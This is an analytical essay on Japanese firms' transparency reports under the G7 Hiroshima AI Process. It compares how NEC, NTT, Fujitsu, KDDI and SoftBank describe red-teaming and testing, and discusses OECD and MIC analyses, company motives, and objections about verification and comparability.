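It is hard to tell how many reports resulted from the events. Hitachi and ABEJA both published in the four months after the July event, but they may already have been preparing their reports. Both published before the November event, so neither can have been responding to it.

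### Keidanren's part

A brief search turned up no public call by Keidanren for its members to report. One could have appeared in its weekly newspaper, *週刊経団連タイムス*, or in a private notice. Neither Keidanren's committee plan for 2025 nor its annual report for 2026 mentions HAIP. Business at OECD issued its supportive statement more than two months after the seven companies made their commitments.

Keidanren could also have encouraged members informally, which might leave no public record. Business federations often pass on news from ministries, and staff from NEC, NTT and Fujitsu would have had plenty of chances to discuss the framework at Keidanren meetings. The effect would have been modest, though, because these companies were already dealing with the government directly.

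Keidanren has experience getting members to fill in voluntary questionnaires. To support start-ups, it created a scheme that scores large companies on how well they work with start-ups, based on whether they give them resources, acquire them, and release staff and businesses to form new ones. About 150 companies took part in the second round in January 2024, and about 200 took part across the two rounds. Each received a report on its results. Keidanren published the names of the ten highest scorers, with KDDI first, and offered participants study sessions and publicity.

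NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu reported in both rounds, and NTT joined in the second. The comparison with Keidanren's start-up scheme is imperfect, since far more companies deal with start-ups than develop advanced AI, and Keidanren was promoting its own scheme. But it had the contacts, the staff and a method that worked. A similar effort for HAIP would probably have left public evidence, such as briefings, lists of participants or published examples, but the evidence of this kind comes from MIC and the University of Tokyo.

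## What the companies' reports show

In their first reports, five Keidanren members described in some detail who manages AI risk and under which rules, but they gave little evidence of how safe their systems are. When the OECD asked how they test their systems, none gave a test result. The five reports, all from April 2025, are NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* and those of the same title by NTT, Fujitsu, KDDI and SoftBank. Every company except SoftBank has since reported again, so some of these practices may have changed.

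### One question, five answers

In question 1c, the OECD asked how an organisation tests a model or system, for example by red-teaming, to decide whether it is fit to leave development. This is a good question for comparing companies because they can publish their test results.

| Company | Main points of the answer | What an outsider could check | What only describes a policy or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
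| NEC | Red-teaming, penetration tests, and a severity score for software flaws before shipment | How the scoring system (CVSS) works, since it is public | The tests themselves; NEC gives no scores and no cut-off |
| NTT | Outside red-teamers for language models that the public uses; internal checks for systems that answer from one organisation's documents | Nothing without asking NTT, which names no tester | Both statements |
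| Fujitsu | A scanner covering more than 7,700 known weaknesses, and a guardrail against attacks, both developed with Ben-Gurion University | The tools and the partnership, through a linked press release | How Fujitsu's own models perform |
| KDDI | Interviews by internal auditors, using a planning-stage checklist; advice from outside experts when needed | The advisory board, which has a public web page | The checklist and the interviews |
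| SoftBank | Compulsory quality checks, no release for a service that fails them, and further training based on red-teaming | Nothing in this answer | The release rule; SoftBank does not give the standards |

The only figure in the five answers is Fujitsu's 7,700, the number of attacks the scanner covers. This is useful, but a reader would also need to know how many of those attacks succeeded against a Fujitsu model. The link for the figure leads to Fujitsu's own press release.

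NEC used the heading "independent external testing" for work that an in-house team or another NEC group company can do, as long as the testers are separate from the project. Most readers would take "external" to mean outside the group, though such testers may well find flaws that the developers missed. NEC said elsewhere that outsiders assess the security of its generative AI, but did not name them.

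KDDI barely answered the question. Auditors who hold interviews about a planning checklist are assessing what the company intends to do, because there may not be a system to test yet. In a later answer, KDDI said it runs tests in an isolated environment before commercial launch, but did not say what it tests for.

SoftBank made the strongest commitment of the five, because a rule against releasing a failed service could cost it money. The commitment would have been much more convincing if SoftBank had given an example of a release it had stopped or delayed. NTT's answer is useful because NTT commits to outside testing for one clearly defined group of models, so a customer or journalist could ask who did the testing and when.

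### Elsewhere in the reports

Some other answers are easier to check. SoftBank said that it publishes model cards (short documents on a model's structure and limits) for its public models, and it linked to part of its safety-evaluation data. A researcher could run similar tests on those models. KDDI holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It also said that its subsidiary ELYZA does not use data from websites that forbid collection in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. A website owner could check that statement against the site's records, at least if ELYZA's software identifies itself.

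The companies were most precise about ordinary information security. NEC scans its internet-facing servers for weaknesses four times a year, and NTT, Fujitsu and KDDI review their security measures at least annually. Companies have followed security standards for years and know how to describe their compliance. These routines help protect a model from theft, but they do not test whether it gives dangerous advice.

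SoftBank said it had not had any incidents, but it did not define the term, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's harmful answer would count. NEC explains problems to the customers concerned and does not publish them. KDDI shares information with public institutions and industry associations, and NTT planned to share cases within its group. All five companies said they use incident reports to identify risks, but the OECD had asked only for a yes or no answer.

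The answers on training data follow a similar pattern. NEC and Fujitsu, which sell mainly to other businesses, give customers information on request or through contracts. NTT does not publish its sources. SoftBank cited its safety-evaluation data instead of its training data.

The reports are often most informative where a company admitted a gap. NEC, NTT, KDDI and SoftBank all said they had no programme to reward people who report flaws. NTT was still planning help desks and log monitoring for some systems. It also said that labelling AI-written text could spoil the user's experience, so it dealt with the matter in service agreements. This falls short of what the Code encourages under action 7, and NTT said so publicly. Companies have little reason to invent weaknesses, so these admissions are more credible than their general assurances.

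NTT's report also shows how confusing company-wide answers can be. In one place NTT described filtering the data for the language models it provides. In another it said its systems use existing models, which it does not train further. Both statements could be true of different parts of a large group, but NTT did not explain which part each statement described.

### The OECD's and MIC's analyses

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), in September 2025. It reviewed all the reports available by the end of May that year, which came from 20 organisations, and found that they identify and evaluate risks in very different ways, though broadly in line with frameworks such as the OECD AI Principles.

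The OECD's public summaries described many organisations' methods as increasingly sophisticated, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to test AI, according to the business chamber EACCNY's copy of the press release, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. The OECD also saw "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". These claims are too strong for the evidence. The 20 reports came from the first round, so there were no earlier reports to compare them with, and the organisations had chosen to take part. The reports could show that many companies said they used adversarial testing in 2025, but not that its use was growing.

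Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications could draw on reports from 25 organisations for its June 2026 guide. It found from the answers to question 1c that many organisations use adversarial exercises, including purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together. Many also set thresholds to classify risks, test in environments separate from live systems, and combine measures such as bias scores with expert judgement. Many consult outside experts, though some use no external body.

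MIC wrote "many" and "some" without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means 13 organisations or 22. The five Keidanren members fit its description of testing fairly well, since all but KDDI mentioned red-teaming in their answers to 1c. MIC collected useful examples and did not grade the reports. A company could copy a plausible answer from the guide without doing the work it describes. Like the OECD, MIC worked from what the companies had written about themselves.

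### Why companies reported and what it cost them

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report: all seven Japanese companies, plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews took place online in April and May 2025 and lasted about 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had been responsible for drafting their company's answers. They spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, which probably made them franker. The other eight organisations, several of them very small, did not take part, so the study provides little evidence of how burdensome reporting is for a small firm.

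The companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted recognition from the G7 and the OECD, or hoped that one report would eventually satisfy several countries' rules. Others wrote for their own governments, to show that they were responsible and to influence future regulation. Companies that sell to businesses wanted to give customers information for purchasing decisions, while others cared more about their reputation with the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.

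Many interviewees also valued the internal effect of answering the questions, which required several departments to agree on what the company did and who was responsible for it. This may be the scheme's most solid benefit so far, because it doesn't depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. The companies' public explanations are less revealing. In *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), Tokyo College's flyer for the University of Tokyo's handbook, NTT called risk management an area for collaboration rather than competition, and KDDI said trustworthy AI was essential to its vision.

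The effort required depended on how much a company had already written down. Some interviewees mostly reorganised public information, while others had to collect new data and prepare documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved and to coordinate their answers. Interviewees were also unsure what some questions meant, how much detail to give, and whether to describe a particular model or the whole company.

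Ema and colleagues gave no figures for hours or money. In version 2.0, the OECD added an optional question about the staff time and annual expense of compliance work. If enough companies answer it, their answers will provide some evidence for the debate over burdens, in which Keidanren offered no numbers in 2023.

### Objections and replies

Nobody outside the company verifies a report, which is the most serious objection to the scheme. Defenders reply that audits would discourage companies from volunteering and should be handled separately. Ema and colleagues roughly agreed, suggesting that the scheme should give companies credit for openness and that external audits might work better through other mechanisms. Companies are sensitive about being judged. When the researchers showed a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly.

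This reply has some merit. A company that expects an audit may disclose less or decide not to take part, and a signed public statement gives employees, customers and competitors something to contradict. But they can contradict a statement only if it is specific enough to be wrong, and few of the answers to question 1c are. If audits belong in a separate mechanism, someone would also have to create it.

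The absence of penalties is easier to defend. Preferred Networks opposed heavy reporting duties at the AI Policy Study Group's hearing on 10 September 2024, but it was among the first companies to report. A light scheme can therefore attract a company that would have resisted a demanding one. However, governments could keep reporting voluntary and still punish companies that publish false or misleading reports.

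Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema proposed in January 2026 that pressure from investors could partly replace penalties. One of the 2025 interviewees thought that recognition from shareholders and institutional investors could be a strong motive. But several interviewees said that people inside and outside their companies did not yet understand why the reports mattered. Investors would also need better information. A fund manager could learn from the five answers on testing that SoftBank has a rule against releasing services that fail its checks, but not how often any service fails.

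ABEJA's lawyer raised a more technical problem at the same 2024 hearing, arguing that disclosing safety tests means little without common methods. For example, if NEC and NTT had each reported that their models resisted 95% of attacks, but NEC had used easy attacks and NTT hard ones, the identical figures would be misleading. ABEJA nevertheless published a report in November 2025.

The reports also vary in length, which makes them harder to compare. By Bogen and colleagues' page counts, the nine Japanese reports under version 1.0 averaged about 15 pages and the seven American ones about 28. Microsoft wrote 60 pages and Anthropic 10, so nationality explains only part of the difference. Defenders of the flexible format say it let very different companies take part, including those that use small models or build on other firms' models. Ema and colleagues proposed that each company state its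 intended readers at the start and that all companies use shared definitions of words such as "safety". Both changes would make the reports easier to read, but they would not resolve ABEJA's objection.

The OECD partly dealt with comparability in version 2.0. The tick-boxes separate internal red-teaming from independent third-party red-teaming, and respondents can indicate whether a national AI safety institute took part. They must also explain how they decide that a severe risk is unreasonable. Companies that publish documentation must mark whether it includes a summary of red-teaming results, and the OECD asks for a link. An answer like KDDI's from 2025 would now leave several boxes visibly empty. But the form does not define "independent", so NEC could still have to decide for itself whether a test by a sister company counts. The OECD also does not prescribe a common test.

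Critics can also say that the scheme mostly attracts companies that are already well prepared. Of the 24 organisations in Bogen and colleagues' list, 18 were large, three medium-sized and three tiny. The English handbook from Tokyo College (2026) supports this view. It divides AI governance into seven phases and advises companies preparing a report to assume that phase 4 or 5 is already in place. This is hard to reconcile with the flyer's promise that small firms could join with minimal preparation.

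The defenders' best reply is that reporting itself improves a company's governance, as many interviewees said. NTT's unfinished plans suggest that even a large company did not have everything ready before it reported. But the interviewees had all completed the exercise and had some reason to speak well of it. The OECD has at least made it easier for less prepared organisations to join, since version 2.0 lets respondents say that a supplier handles some of their security under contract. A small firm that gives this answer is being honest about its position, but a reader must then find the supplier's report, if there is one.
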